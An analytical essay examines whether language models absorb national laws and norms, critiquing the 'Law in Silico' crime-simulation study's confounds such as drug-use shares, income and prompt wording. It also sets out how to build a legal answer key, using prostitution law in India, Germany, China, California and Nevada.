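# Whether language models absorb countries' laws and social norms, and how to test it without legal cues

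## What it means for a model to absorb a country's law and norms

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing concerns how people in particular countries live, what they disapprove of and what their courts punish, so a model might absorb a country's laws and norms without anyone intending to teach them. Researchers look for signs of this in simulations, where a model predicts what an imagined person would do from a description of them. Naming the person's country can be enough to change how often the model predicts that they will break a rule. Some researchers take such a shift as evidence that the model has absorbed how lenient the country's law is, but it could have several other causes.

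Suppose a prompt describes a 30-year-old man from the Netherlands with vocational training, a steady job and an average income. A friend offers him three grams of cannabis to take home, and the model has to pick the most likely outcome: he takes it, he declines, or he changes the subject. A second version replaces "the Netherlands" with "France" and is otherwise identical. Neither version mentions a statute, a fine or the police. If the Dutchman takes the cannabis in 300 of 1,000 runs and the Frenchman in 200 (invented figures), the country's name has made the difference, and the problem is to work out what the model associates with that name. The layout follows *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which combined a profile of this kind with a scene and a set of lettered options. In its template, the line naming the country and the line about punishment are both optional.

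### How a text predictor comes to simulate a person

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model sees the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of what actually came next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires more than grammar. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a method of multiplication, and continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some representation of what each wants. Good prediction should also require some representation of law and custom. A Dutch news report about a man with three grams of cannabis in his pocket probably continues differently from a French one, and a model will predict both better if its parameters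 encode the difference.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea in a formula. Write u for the next utterance, c for the context so far and z for everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as mood, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

In words, the probability of an utterance is an average over all the people who might be speaking, with each person weighted by how well he or she fits the context. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that a model would infer the speaker because a speaker's traits persist from one document to the next, so a good guess about them makes the rest of the text easier to predict. In the cannabis prompt, the words "from the Netherlands" change the weights by making some men more likely than others. They can also change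 what any given man does, because they give information about his surroundings. As Kang and colleagues stress, a handful of demographic traits leaves most of an individual unspecified, so two runs of one prompt can produce two quite different Dutchmen without any error by the model.

However, all this training is on text, which is an uneven record of conduct. Kang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model approximates human speech, but their argument assumes a representative collection of writing. People write far more about arrests, scandals and weekends in Amsterdam than about declining a joint, so a model that predicted text perfectly could still misjudge how often people do things.

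Post-training, the second stage, turns the predictor into an assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this stage may include further training on curated conversations, rewards derived from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, "the Assistant", out of the many the model learned to simulate, but they are unsure how complete that description is.

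This second stage makes models worse at simulating the variety in what people write. Kang and colleagues compared seven open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each model wrote the human's next turn in conversations from five collections, eight times per context. The pretrained versions gave real human turns roughly the same likelihood as their own output. The tuned versions gave their own output a much higher likelihood than the human turns, so they wrote within a narrower range than people do. Most simulation work, including that of Wang and colleagues, still uses tuned models because they follow instructions.

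A simulated profile therefore draws on both stages. The model's associations with Dutch and French men come largely from pretraining, while post-training affects how it handles a request to predict one of them, including any reluctance to depict someone breaking the law. The size of this effect is hard to predict. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the narrowing of outputs concentrates in the assistant role, where it is strongest for the default Assistant, and is weaker when a prompt sets up another character. The cannabis prompt falls somewhere between the two, because an assistant answers a question about a man with a single letter and never speaks as him. The contrast between countries may survive if post-training lowers simulated rule-breaking by a similar amount for each, but if the amount varies, part of the contrast reflects a developer's choices.

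### The country prior and the four facts it might track

The quantity at stake is the country prior, which can be written as

P(act | country, situation, no legal cue)

A model's prior is the probability that it chooses or approves an act, given a country and a situation, when the prompt contains no legal cue. A legal cue is any wording that indicates whether the act is lawful, how the authorities punish it or how likely punishment is. Even a verb like "steal" is a cue, because it implies a legal judgement. Researchers estimate the prior by running a prompt many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probability of each answer letter from the model. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 profiles and ran each one once. They call the version without punishment information the baseline condition and compare the other versions with it.

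"Prior" here means only that the model has not yet been given any legal information. The number is specific to one model and one wording of the prompt, and it is not necessarily a forecast of what people would do. Suppose that 6 in 100 men like the one in the prompt would take the cannabis. The most likely behaviour of each man is to decline, so a model that followed the instruction literally would answer "decline" every time. It would answer "take" 6% of the time only if it interpreted "most likely" loosely and gave each answer in proportion to how often such men would choose it.

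At least four facts about a country could move the prior. Written law is what statutes and courts permit or forbid at a given date. Enforcement is how often and how severely the authorities apply the law. Social tolerance is how acceptable people in the country say an act is, which researchers usually measure by survey. Frequency is how many people do it.

Cannabis shows how these can disagree. Possession is a criminal offence in the Netherlands, but an adult with no more than five grams loses the drug and, as a rule, faces no prosecution, according to the Dutch government's *Am I committing a criminal offence*. The "coffee shops" that sell cannabis also break the written law and operate under the same policy of toleration. In France, drug use carries up to a year in prison and a fine of €3,750, but someone caught with a small quantity can instead receive a fixed fine of €500 without trial,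 according to *What is the risk for drug use?* on the French government's information site, Service-Public. The written laws differ, since the Dutch one does not punish adults for use as such. But both states forbid what the man in the prompt is about to do, and the larger difference is in what happens to him afterwards.

Cannabis use seems, if anything, more common in France than in the Netherlands, despite the Dutch coffee shops. International CBC, a cannabis-industry outlet reporting 2026 figures from the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), says 6.3% of adults in France and 5.5% in the Netherlands used it in the last month. For use in the last year, it gives 10.8% in France, while Statistics Netherlands, in *Life style; personal characteristics*, reports 6.7% for the Dutch in 2024. That Dutch figure includes everyone aged 12 and over, whereas the French surveys cover ages 18 to 64, according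 to EUDA's *Cannabis* (2026), so age probably accounts for some of the gap. The agency's *European Drug Report 2026* also advises caution when comparing countries on a single measure.

A model that had learned about enforcement would produce the order in the invented result of 300 against 200. A model that had learned about frequency would put the two men close together or reverse them, and one that had learned only whether possession is an offence would show no difference. A loose association between the Netherlands and cannabis, picked up from travel writing and jokes, would give the same order as enforcement, so this comparison alone cannot distinguish the two.

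Tolerance also varies independently of the law. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports a 25-country survey in which 53% of French adults called a married person's affair morally unacceptable, compared with 92% in Indonesia and Turkey. About half of French adults therefore condemn something that French law does not punish. If a model made simulated French spouses hesitate to have an affair, that would be a sensible reflection of French opinion, but it would not show whether the model had absorbed French law.

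### Three claims and the evidence each would need

Saying that a model "has absorbed a country's law" can mean that it can state the law. This can be tested with direct questions whose answers a lawyer could check, such as whether possessing three grams of cannabis is an offence in France and what the maximum penalty is. The answer key needs a date because laws change. According to EUDA, Germany legislated in February 2024 to allow possession of small amounts of cannabis, and Czechia legislated in January 2026 to allow up to three home-grown plants. A model whose training data end before such a change can give only the old rule. The questions must also distinguish whether possession is an offence from whether it is prosecuted. Otherwise, answers of "legal" and "illegal but tolerated" for the Netherlands will be hard to score.

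A different claim is that the model's simulated people behave as if they knew the law. Wang and colleagues interpret their result this way, in which a model seemed to reflect one country's leniency toward prostitution with no legal cue in the prompt. A good score on a legal quiz would not establish this claim, because a model can state a rule when asked and still not use it when predicting a choice. A model may also reproduce conduct that the law has shaped, learned from stories and news, and still get the statute wrong. Supporting the claim requires simulated choices that follow the law across many acts and countries, including cases where the law differs from opinion and habit. Even then, a perfect fit would be suspicious, because real people often have only a rough idea of the law and a faithful simulation should reproduce their mistakes.

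For someone deploying a chatbot, the most important claim is that the assistant itself is more lenient toward users or requests from some countries. A researcher can test this without asking the model to simulate anyone. One user mentions living in Amsterdam, another mentions Lyon, both ask the same question about cannabis, and the researcher compares refusals, warnings and the completeness of the help. A high rate of simulated rule-breaking doesn't establish leniency, because a model can predict that a Dutch man would accept cannabis and still refuse to help him get it.

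A character's traits can carry over to the assistant, however. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained further on third-person stories about human characters. The Assistant then showed those characters' traits, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. That transfer came from additional training, whereas a country name in a prompt changes no parameters. The result makes a link between simulated people and the assistant plausible enough to test, but it does not show that leniency passes from simulated people to the assistant.

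### Why a match with the law is weak evidence

If the simulated people of a country with lenient law break the rule more often, the result fits the hypothesis that the model learned the law. But it could also reflect one of the other three facts, because the four are often correlated. Lenient law tends to go with tolerant opinion, and where both are present, people may do the thing more openly and write about it more. With only two countries, a model that ordered them at random would agree with the law half the time. Four countries, two of them permissive, make a slightly better test, but a random order would still put the permissive pair on top one time in six.

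A deeper difficulty is that changing one detail in a prompt can also change what the model assumes about details left unstated. Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this with groceries in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked a small OpenAI model whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. They also had it fill in details that the prompt left blank. When the stated price rose, so did the prices the model supplied for the shopper's previous purchase and for a competing product. About 1,000 human respondents bought less as prices rose, while the simulated demand rose before it fell. Adding demographic details to the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it, and stating rival prices made them more prominent than they are for ordinary shoppers.

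Changing the country in a prompt is a much larger change than changing a price. Swapping the Netherlands for France may alter the man's religion, his neighbourhood, where the friend got the cannabis and what his mother would think of it. Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not fix this, because the ambiguity is in the prompt. They propose telling the model how the experiment works, for instance that the price varies while everything else stays fixed, and this improved results in every model they tried. The method is harder to apply to countries because, unlike a shop setting a price at random, nobody can swap a country and hold everything else about it fixed. The nearest equivalent is to keep the man French and vary the description of French law in the prompt. This isolates the effect of the law, but it adds a legal cue, so it measures how the model responds to legal information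 rather than what it already associated with France.

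## The simulated-crime study that reported a legal prior

In *Law in Silico*, first released in October 2025, Wang and colleagues gave tens of thousands of simulated people a chance to steal a handbag, hit a man with a bottle or have sex for money. Some prompts stated a likely punishment and others did not. The claim that a model had absorbed one country's leniency toward prostitution comes from comparing responses to the two kinds of prompt.

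### How the experiment worked

Wang and colleagues identify the four countries only as A, B, C and D. A and B are developed, and C and D are developing. The population statistics make some of them easy to guess. For example, D is 79.8% Hindu and 14.2% Muslim, which suggests it is India.

The study used 10,000 generated profiles for each country. Ages were spread evenly from 18 to 65, and 51% of the profiles were male. Education, employment, religion, drug use and gang involvement followed statistics for the country. The sampling also preserved some links between traits, so income depended on education and sex, and people aged 25 or under were 1.75 times as likely to use drugs as older people of the same sex.

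Each profile then became a short first-person description that included the person's age, sex, education, job status and income, whether they used drugs, and whether they had been involved in gangs. Besides the country's name, optional lines could give the person's religion and a "society background", a passage on topics such as economic development, social cohesion, gun laws and immigration. A scene and three lettered options followed, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

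In the theft scene, a person who craves luxury sees a Hermès bag in a shop window and cannot afford it. The person can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer on the person, laughs and shoves them, and the person grabs a bottle. The person can hit the stranger on the head with it, walk away, or yell and call security. In the prostitution scene, a person short of money is in a foreign city late at night when a stranger offers them a large sum for sex. The person can agree, refuse or negotiate for more.

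Wang and colleagues treat theft and assault as crimes in all four countries. They classify prostitution as illegal in C and most of A, and as legal but regulated in B and D. This classification simplifies some complicated statutes.

The study used two open-weight models released in 2024, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each ran at a temperature of 1, which means it picked answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them. The simulated crime rate is the share of profiles that chose the crime, or the sale of sex. The rates per 10,000 people in the baseline condition were as follows.

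| | A (developed) | B (developed) | C (developing) | D (developing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, official rate | 135 | 157 | 1 | 4 |
| Theft, Qwen | 116 | 179 | 3 | 28 |
| Theft, Llama | 103 | 159 | 10 | 241 |
| Assault, official rate | 26 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Assault, Qwen | 25 | 22 | 1 | 217 |
| Assault, Llama | 1,199 | 713 | 3,624 | 4,100 |
| Prostitution, legal status | illegal | legal | illegal | legal |
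| Prostitution, Qwen | 148 | 194 | 7 | 461 |
| Prostitution, Llama | 369 | 538 | 2 | 527 |

Qwen's rates for theft and assault come close to the official ones in A, B and C, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation reflects the real world. But an official rate divides crimes by all residents, including those who never had a tempting opportunity, while the simulated rate is the chance that a person commits one particular act when given an opportunity. A cheaper bag or a ruder stranger would presumably change the simulated rate but not the official one, so a close match in absolute numbers is partly luck.

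### From a baseline to a claim about law

The claim about law comes from a different comparison, in which Wang and colleagues added a line about punishment to the prompt. They wrote six levels for each scene. For prostitution, level 0 means no legal consequences, because sex work is "tolerated or legal". At level 1 the person can expect a verbal warning or a request to leave, at level 2 a fine or brief detention, and at level 3 arrest and a criminal charge. Level 4 brings a jail sentence and a public record, and level 5 brings years in prison and deportation. The published charts cover levels 0 to 3 for Qwen, which chose prostitution at these rates per 10,000:

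| | Baseline | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (illegal) | 148 | 1,887 | 314 | 32 | 0 |
| B (legal) | 194 | 1,083 | 230 | 164 | 0 |
| C (illegal) | 7 | 1,782 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| D (legal) | 461 | 637 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

In D, the baseline is close to the rate at level 0 and far above the rate at level 1. Wang and colleagues infer that D's social background had already led Qwen to expect leniency, with no legal information in the prompt. They add that language models can internalise legal environments, and write in their conclusion that current models have "strong legal prior knowledge".

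This follows only if D is lenient toward prostitution and the baseline matches level 0. A match with a level must also mean that the model had assumed that level of punishment, and the assumption must come from what the model knows about D's law rather than from something else in the prompt or something else the model associates with D. Whether D is lenient depends on its statutes and courts, but the published results are relevant to the other three conditions. The ratios and adjusted rates below are not in *Law in Silico*, but anyone can calculate them from its tables and charts.

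The match is only approximate. Qwen's simulated people in D agreed to sex for money 38% more often at level 0 than at baseline, and with 10,000 profiles in each condition, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Still, the two rates are much closer in D than in A, B or C. The baseline rate is 72% of the level 0 rate in D, compared with 18% in B, 8% in A and less than 1% in C.

Part of the reason is that D's rate at level 0 is so low. When the prompt ruled out legal consequences, 6.4% of the people in D agreed, compared with 17.8% in C and 18.9% in A. All of them had the same information about punishment, so the difference between countries must come from something other than expected punishment. If people in D had agreed as often as those in C at level 0, the same baseline would have been only about a quarter of the level 0 rate, too low to be called a match.

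The bigger problem is the assumption that a baseline reveals which punishment the model associates with an act. The paper classifies prostitution as legal in both B and D, but B's baseline of 194 falls between the rates for a warning and for a fine or brief detention. By the reasoning that Wang and colleagues apply to D, this would mean that Qwen associates prostitution in B with punishment, and so has learned D's law but got B's wrong.

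Assault gives stranger results. The baseline rate is 25 per 10,000 in A and 22 in B, but the rates fall to 1 and 2 at level 1, where bar staff warn the attacker or remove him. If the baseline reflected an expected punishment, that punishment would have to be milder than a warning for smashing a bottle over a man's head. For theft in A, the baseline of 116 is almost identical to the 113 at level 1, a warning or a small fine. Wang and colleagues find this realistic because a single shoplifting offence in most of A may bring only minor consequences, but the scene involves a Hermès bag, which can cost thousands of dollars.

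A simpler explanation for a baseline close to level 0 is that the model didn't consider the law. Someone who never thinks about the police acts much like someone who knows the police will leave him alone. Qwen's baseline is well below level 0 elsewhere, but that doesn't rule out this explanation for D, because people can turn down an offer of money for sex for many reasons besides the law.

Adding a line about punishment can change more than the expected punishment, just as a new price changed other details in the shopping prompts that Gui and Toubia tested. For example, the level 0 wording "people rarely get in trouble for it" might lead the model to answer for a district where such deals are routine. The higher rate would then partly reflect custom. The wording also doesn't separate written law from enforcement, so even an exact match with level 0 wouldn't show which of the two the model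 had learned.

### Comparing prostitution with theft and assault

If Qwen had absorbed the difference in prostitution law, the gap between a country where prostitution is legal and one where it is illegal should be larger for prostitution than for acts that are crimes in both. Qwen's rate in D is about 66 times its rate in C for prostitution, and 217 times for assault. The assault ratio depends on a single assault in C, so it is far too imprecise to show that the gap for assault is really larger. But since a large gap also appears for assault, which is a crime in both countries, the 66-fold gap for prostitution is no reason to look for a legal cause.

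The comparison between A and B involves larger counts. Qwen's rate in B is 1.3 times its rate in A for prostitution and 1.5 times for theft, which is illegal in both. Llama's ratio is about 1.5 for both acts. Neither model shows an increase in B that is specific to prostitution.

Llama's results for C and D are more favourable to the claim. Its rate for prostitution is about 264 times as high in D as in C, compared with 24 times for theft and 1.1 times for assault. Knowledge of the law would produce this kind of pattern. However, only two simulated people in C agreed to prostitution, and the make-up of C's population could also explain the pattern.

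For prostitution, both models also rank B and D, where it is legal, above A and C, where it is illegal. A random order would do this one time in six. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same population statistics. Llama also ranks B and D above A and C for theft, even though theft is a crime in all four countries. Qwen ranks C last on all three acts. If something other than law keeps C at the bottom, A would still rank below both B and D by chance one time in three.

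### The drug users behind the rates

Something other than law keeps C at the bottom. Wang and colleagues break down the baseline results by the traits in the profiles, and the totals show that these results are Qwen's. Every simulated person who agreed to sex for money in A, B and D was a drug user, as were six of the seven in C. Theft and assault follow the same pattern in all four countries. Across the three scenes, Qwen chose the crime or the sale of sex about 1,400 times, and all but one of those choices came from a profile that included the sentence "I use drugs".

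The researchers, not the model, decided how many profiles contained that sentence. They used public health reports and criminological studies to set the share of drug users at 25% in A, 11.8% in B, about 0.05% in C and 7.5% in D. With so few drug users, C was very unlikely to have a high rate of any simulated crime.

To see how much this matters, write s for the share of drug users in a country. The overall rate is then

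rate = s × (rate among drug users) + (1 − s) × (rate among everyone else)

In A, for example, 5.92% of the drug users agreed and nobody else did, so the rate is 0.25 × 5.92%, or 1.48%, which matches the published figure. Standardisation, a common method in the study of disease and death rates, replaces the four values of s with a single one, so that the countries differ only in how each type of person behaves. The last row of this table uses s = 10%.

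| Prostitution, Qwen, baseline | A (illegal) | B (legal) | C (illegal) | D (legal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drug users set by the researchers | 25% | 11.8% | 0.05% | 7.5% |
| Drug users who agreed | 5.9% | 16.4% | 85.7% (6 of 7) | 66.2% |
| Others who agreed | 0% | 0% | 0.01% (1 person) | 0% |
| Published overall rate | 1.48% | 1.94% | 0.07% | 4.61% |
| Overall rate if 10% used drugs | 0.59% | 1.64% | 8.58% | 6.62% |

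C moves from last place to first. The rate among C's drug users is based on only seven people and could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, so the order of C and D is uncertain. But even 42% is well above B's 16.4%, so with equal numbers of drug users, a country where prostitution is illegal would rank above one where it is legal. The ranking would follow wealth, with the two developing countries above the two developed ones. The choice of 10% doesn't affect this ranking, because almost no non-users agreed in any country.

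The difference between A and B also remains after the adjustment, and it shows no sign of an effect of law. Among drug users, B's rate is 2.8 times A's for prostitution, 3.6 times for theft and 2.2 times for assault.

A drug user may be a more unusual person in C than in A, and Qwen might treat C's drug users as desperate or as hardened rule-breakers. The 8.58% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how people in C would behave if drug use were more common there. The original comparison is still flawed, because the low published rate for C reflects how rarely the sentence about drugs appeared, and that frequency was entered into the simulation by hand.

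Roughly 18,000 of the people in B and D, where Wang and colleagues say prostitution is legal, did not use drugs. None of them agreed, although the scene describes them as short of money and tempted. If Qwen had absorbed that the act was lawful, some of them might have been expected to agree. The model may treat "I do not use drugs" as a sign that someone generally behaves well, and this may outweigh anything it has learned about the country.

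There is no such breakdown for Llama. If only its drug users agreed too, its overall rates would imply that about 15% of them agreed in A, 46% in B, 38% in C and 70% in D. The gap between D and C would shrink from 264-fold to less than twofold. B and D would still rank above A and C, although C's position would depend on two people.

Drug use may help explain why the baseline in D, where 461 people agreed, was so close to level 0, where 637 did. D had about 700 to 750 drug users per 10,000 people. If only drug users agreed at level 0, as in the baseline, the rate had little room to rise, regardless of the model's legal prior. This is a guess, because the published breakdown covers only the baseline. Other people can agree at level 0, since 1,782 people did so in C and only a handful of them can have been drug users.

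### What else the prompt conveyed

The prostitution scene is set in "a foreign city", so that city's law applies, not that of the person's home country. A model that reasoned carefully about jurisdiction would treat visitors from C and D as legally the same. A good simulation might still show them behaving differently, because people carry habits and attitudes abroad, but that would be evidence about upbringing or custom, and only indirectly about law.

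The baseline also contains some legal cues. In the scene, no one seems to be around, which suggests a low risk of getting caught, and the person is "unsure about the consequences", which brings punishment to mind. The theft scene uses the word "steal". These cues are the same for every country, so they cannot by themselves create a difference between countries, but they make the baseline a poor measure of what a model does when nobody has mentioned the law.

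It is also somewhat unclear which choices the prostitution rate counts. Wang and colleagues describe each scene as having two legal options and one illegal one, but in the prostitution scene the punishments apply both to agreeing and to negotiating for a higher price. If only "agree" counts toward the rate, a person who negotiates is counted as law-abiding. A country could then have a low rate because its simulated people negotiate more often.

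The countries also differ in income. In the statistics behind the profiles, the median income is about $2,800 a year in D, $5,400 in C, $27,600 in A and $32,000 in B, after adjusting for local prices. A large sum of cash means much more to someone on D's median income than to someone on B's. Qwen's choices vary with income within a country. In A, the simulated people who agreed earned about $17,800 on average, and those who did not earned about $58,100. The higher rate in D could therefore partly reflect the incomes in the prompt, which would not require any knowledge of D.

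The prompts may not have named the country. Wang and colleagues write that each profile included a society background, and they attribute the result for D to that background. Their template treats the country's name as optional, and their description of the experiment does not make clear whether the main runs included it. If the name was absent, the experiment measured how Qwen responds to a passage about a society rather than a country prior, and the content of that passage would matter a great deal. An appendix describes B as having "stricter regulation of social behavior" and D as having entrenched social hierarchies and a strong religious identity. If a phrase like the one about B appeared in a prompt, it would be close to a legal cue and might explain why B's baseline looks less lenient than its law.

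Differences within D show how much traits unrelated to national law can change the results. Of the simulated Hindus in D, 5.39% agreed to sex for money, nearly eight times the 0.71% of Muslims who did, though both groups live under the same national law on prostitution. D's overall rate is only about three times A's and 2.4 times B's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's portrayal of particular religions may be biased and may exaggerate their link with crime. The same caution should apply to its portrayal of particular countries.

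Wang and colleagues are less cautious in interpreting the results for immigrants. In a separate comparison in A, where the profiles stated immigrant status, 2.44% of simulated immigrants agreed to sex for money, compared with 1.56% of other simulated people. The researchers suggest that language models understand the economic pressures and legal ambiguities that immigrants face. But in B the rates were 2.07% for immigrants and 2.06% for others, so whatever Qwen associated with immigrants in A had no visible effect in B.

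### Under-reporting as an explanation for the gaps

Both models predicted more crime in the developing countries than official figures record, particularly in country D. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the official figures, which they argue often count only reported cases and miss many crimes in poorer countries because of rural populations, limited policing and poor registration. On this view, the simulated rates may be closer to the truth than the official ones, which would make the official rates a poor independent check on the models.

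Police records certainly miss crimes, and probably miss more where there are fewer police, but under-reporting cannot explain both models' assault rates for C. Qwen's rate equals the official rate of 1 per 10,000, while Llama's is 3,624 per 10,000. The authorities in C would be recording every assault if Qwen were right, but only about one in 3,600 if Llama were. For D, Qwen's assault rate is about 72 times the official one, and Llama's is almost 1,400 times. Llama's assault rate for A is 46 times the official one. A is a rich country, where under-reporting is a weaker explanation, and Wang and colleagues accept that the model overestimates there.

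The argument also makes the simulation hard to prove wrong. A simulated rate that matches the official one counts as evidence of realism, and if the simulated rate is higher in a poor country, the excess is attributed to hidden crime. Only a rate well below the official one would count against the simulation, and no simulated rate for C or D is below the official one.

The argument could be tested with an independent estimate of unreported crime. Victimisation surveys provide one by asking a sample of people whether anyone has robbed or attacked them, whether or not they went to the police. If Qwen's rate for assault in D matched such a survey and the police figure did not, under-reporting would be a good explanation. Wang and colleagues list victimisation surveys among the sources of their crime figures, alongside judicial yearbooks and police statistics, so it is unclear how far their official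 rates depend on what people report to the police.

There is no official prostitution rate to compare with, so the claim about D cannot be checked this way. The simulated choices also may not resemble the real sex trade. Most people who sell sex are women, but in A, B and D simulated men agreed more often than simulated women (5.55% versus 3.60% in D).

The claim about law needs its own prediction, made before anyone sees the results. One possible prediction is that the baseline will be close to level 0 where an act is legal and far below it where the act is illegal. D fits this reasonably well. B does not, and if that doesn't count against the claim, it is hard to see what result would. A and C also fit, but they are weak evidence because the baseline in both countries was also far below level 0 for theft and assault.

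Wang and colleagues have changed how they describe the comparison with crime data. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they wrote that the simulated people could largely reproduce large-scale crime trends. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they write that they calibrate the simulated behaviour against real crime data and that it captures realistic sociological correlations. If calibration means adjusting the simulation until it fits the crime figures, a good fit is no longer a test of the simulation.

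### What survives

The best-supported result is that Qwen uses information about punishment given in the prompt, whether or not it has learned any country's law. Its rates fell sharply between level 0 and level 1 in all four countries and all three scenes, and reached zero at level 3.

Qwen's baseline was also below level 0 in all twelve combinations of country and act. So when nobody mentions punishment, the simulated people do not behave as though it were impossible. Their restraint might come from an expectation of punishment, from what the model learned about how decent people behave, or from post-training that made the model less likely to depict wrongdoing.

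The result for D is also still of some interest. Its baseline for prostitution was 72% of the level 0 rate, compared with only 4% for theft and 15% for assault. The highest figure for any other combination was 23%, for assault in A. A general association between D and crime would not produce this pattern, because it should have raised the theft baseline too. The shortage of drug users would not produce it either. It could explain why the level 0 rate was low, but not why two-thirds of D's drug users agreed to sex for money at baseline while only 3% of them stole the bag.

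Something about the prostitution scene therefore made it different for simulated people from D, and lenient law is one possible explanation. But six of the seven drug users in C made the same choice, although Wang and colleagues class prostitution as illegal throughout that country. Poverty could explain the choices in both countries, since the scene offers a large sum of cash to someone who needs it.

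## What the law says, and whether models know it

Wang and colleagues sorted their four countries by whether prostitution is legal or illegal, and their claim about the model depends on that sorting. These categories are too coarse to check a model against, because most countries permit some parts of the sex trade and punish others. A better check needs a detailed account of each country's law and evidence that the model can state that law when asked.

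### Turning a statute into an answer key

An answer key divides a law into facts that a lawyer can check one at a time. For each rule, it should record the exact act, who is liable, the maximum and usual penalties, the region where the rule applies, and the dates it was in force. Rules on the sale of sex between adults need all of these details.

India's main statute on sex work, the Immoral Traffic (Prevention) Act of 1956, does not punish an adult for selling sex in private. Soliciting in public carries up to six months in prison for a first offence, or seven days to three months if the offender is a man. Selling sex within 200 metres of a school, hospital or place of worship carries up to three months for both seller and client. Keeping a brothel carries one to three years for a first conviction, and the Act defines a brothel to include premises that two or more sex workers use for their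 mutual gain. Two sex workers who share a flat for safety can therefore break the law by working there, though one woman working there alone may not.

Germany allows adults to sell sex voluntarily but prohibits pimping and exploitation, according to a City of Mainz information sheet. Two federal acts apply throughout the country to sellers, clients and businesses, according to BMFSFJ, the federal ministry for families. The newer one has been in force since 1 July 2017, according to the City of Salzgitter's *Prostitutes Protection Act* page. It requires sellers to register and attend regular health counselling, and businesses to have a permit. Someone who sells sex once, on impulse, will probably not have registered, so they can breach the rules of the trade without committing a crime. States, cities and municipalities can add their own rules, and authorities sometimes act without any legal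 basis, according to *Sex work and law*, a guide from the German HIV organisation Deutsche Aidshilfe.

In China, selling sex is illegal but not ordinarily a crime. The police punish it under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, without a criminal trial. The current text, published by the Fujian provincial government, sets ten to fifteen days' detention for both seller and buyer, with an optional fine of up to 5,000 yuan. In minor cases, the penalty is at most five days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. Introducing people into the trade or sheltering them can bring a similar administrative penalty, but the police must refer any case that looks like a crime to the criminal process. Organising prostitution is a crime.

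The maximum penalty can be much higher than what a particular person would face. In 2026 the Beijing municipal government published draft penalty guidelines for the city's police. Under the draft, a case is minor if the two people have agreed on a price or exchanged money but have not had sex. The prostitution scene in the simulated-crime study closely resembles such a case, because the person only decides whether to accept an offer. Someone caught by the Beijing police at that point would face at most five days in detention, rather than the maximum of fifteen.

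The question "Is prostitution legal in the United States?" has no correct one-word answer, because the states make most of the law on prostitution. California treats both selling and buying sex as misdemeanours. In 2025 it added an offence that applies only to buyers, loitering in public with the intent to buy sex (Counsel Stack, *California § 653.25*, 2026). Nevada has no one-word answer either, because it permits prostitution only in licensed brothels. Its counties decide whether to license them, but state law bars licences in any county with 700,000 or more people, which excludes Clark County and therefore Las Vegas.

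| | Adult sells sex in private | Buyer | Running a brothel | Variation within the jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No offence in itself | No offence in itself | One to three years in prison for a first conviction | Stricter near schools, hospitals and places of worship |
| Germany | Lawful, with compulsory registration | Lawful, with conditions | Lawful with a permit | State and local restrictions |
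| China | Administrative penalty, up to 15 days' detention | Same as seller | Crime | Local guidelines on what counts as minor |
| California | Misdemeanour | Misdemeanour | Crime | Little for the basic offence |
| Nevada | Misdemeanour outside a licensed brothel | Same as seller | Lawful with a county licence | Depends on the county |

Each cell can become a question in plain words. For China, a researcher could ask whether the police can detain an adult for selling sex (yes) and whether a court would ordinarily convict her of a crime for it (no). If the researcher asked only whether prostitution is "legal", a model that had learned both facts could reasonably answer in more than one way, and its score would depend on how it interpreted the word.

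If country D is India, Wang and colleagues' label for it, "legal but regulated", fits badly, because India has no national system of licences or registration for sex work. Their premise is still partly right for the choice in the scene, because Indian law is lenient toward a person who privately accepts an offer. It would be wrong for someone who went out to solicit.

The entry for China also has to use the version of the law in force when the model came out. NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China* lists versions that took effect in 2006, 2013 and 2026. Both models in the simulated-crime study came out in 2024, so a researcher should score them against the 2013 text.

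### Why crime figures cannot replace the answer key

It may seem easier to skip the statutes and compare a model's behaviour with official crime rates. But a crime rate combines several things, which a rough formula separates:

recorded offences per person = acts per person × share of acts that are offences × share of offences that the authorities record

Only the middle term describes the written law. The product is zero if a country fully legalises an act, or if it bans the act and nobody enforces the ban. Two countries with identical statutes can have very different rates because people in one commit the act more often or its police record more of it.

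The problem is worse for the sale of sex than for theft, because the buyer and seller both have reason to keep quiet, while a shop usually has reason to report a stolen bag. The number of recorded offences therefore depends heavily on how often the police look for them. In China, a case that ends in an administrative penalty may not appear in the criminal statistics, even if the seller spent two weeks in detention.

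Enforcement needs its own measure. The most direct is the risk of a penalty, which is the share of people who did the act in the past year whom the police fined, detained or prosecuted. A survey can estimate this by asking people whether they did it and what happened to them. Unlike a police count, the survey includes people who were never caught. It also records the penalties people received, which may differ from those written in the law.

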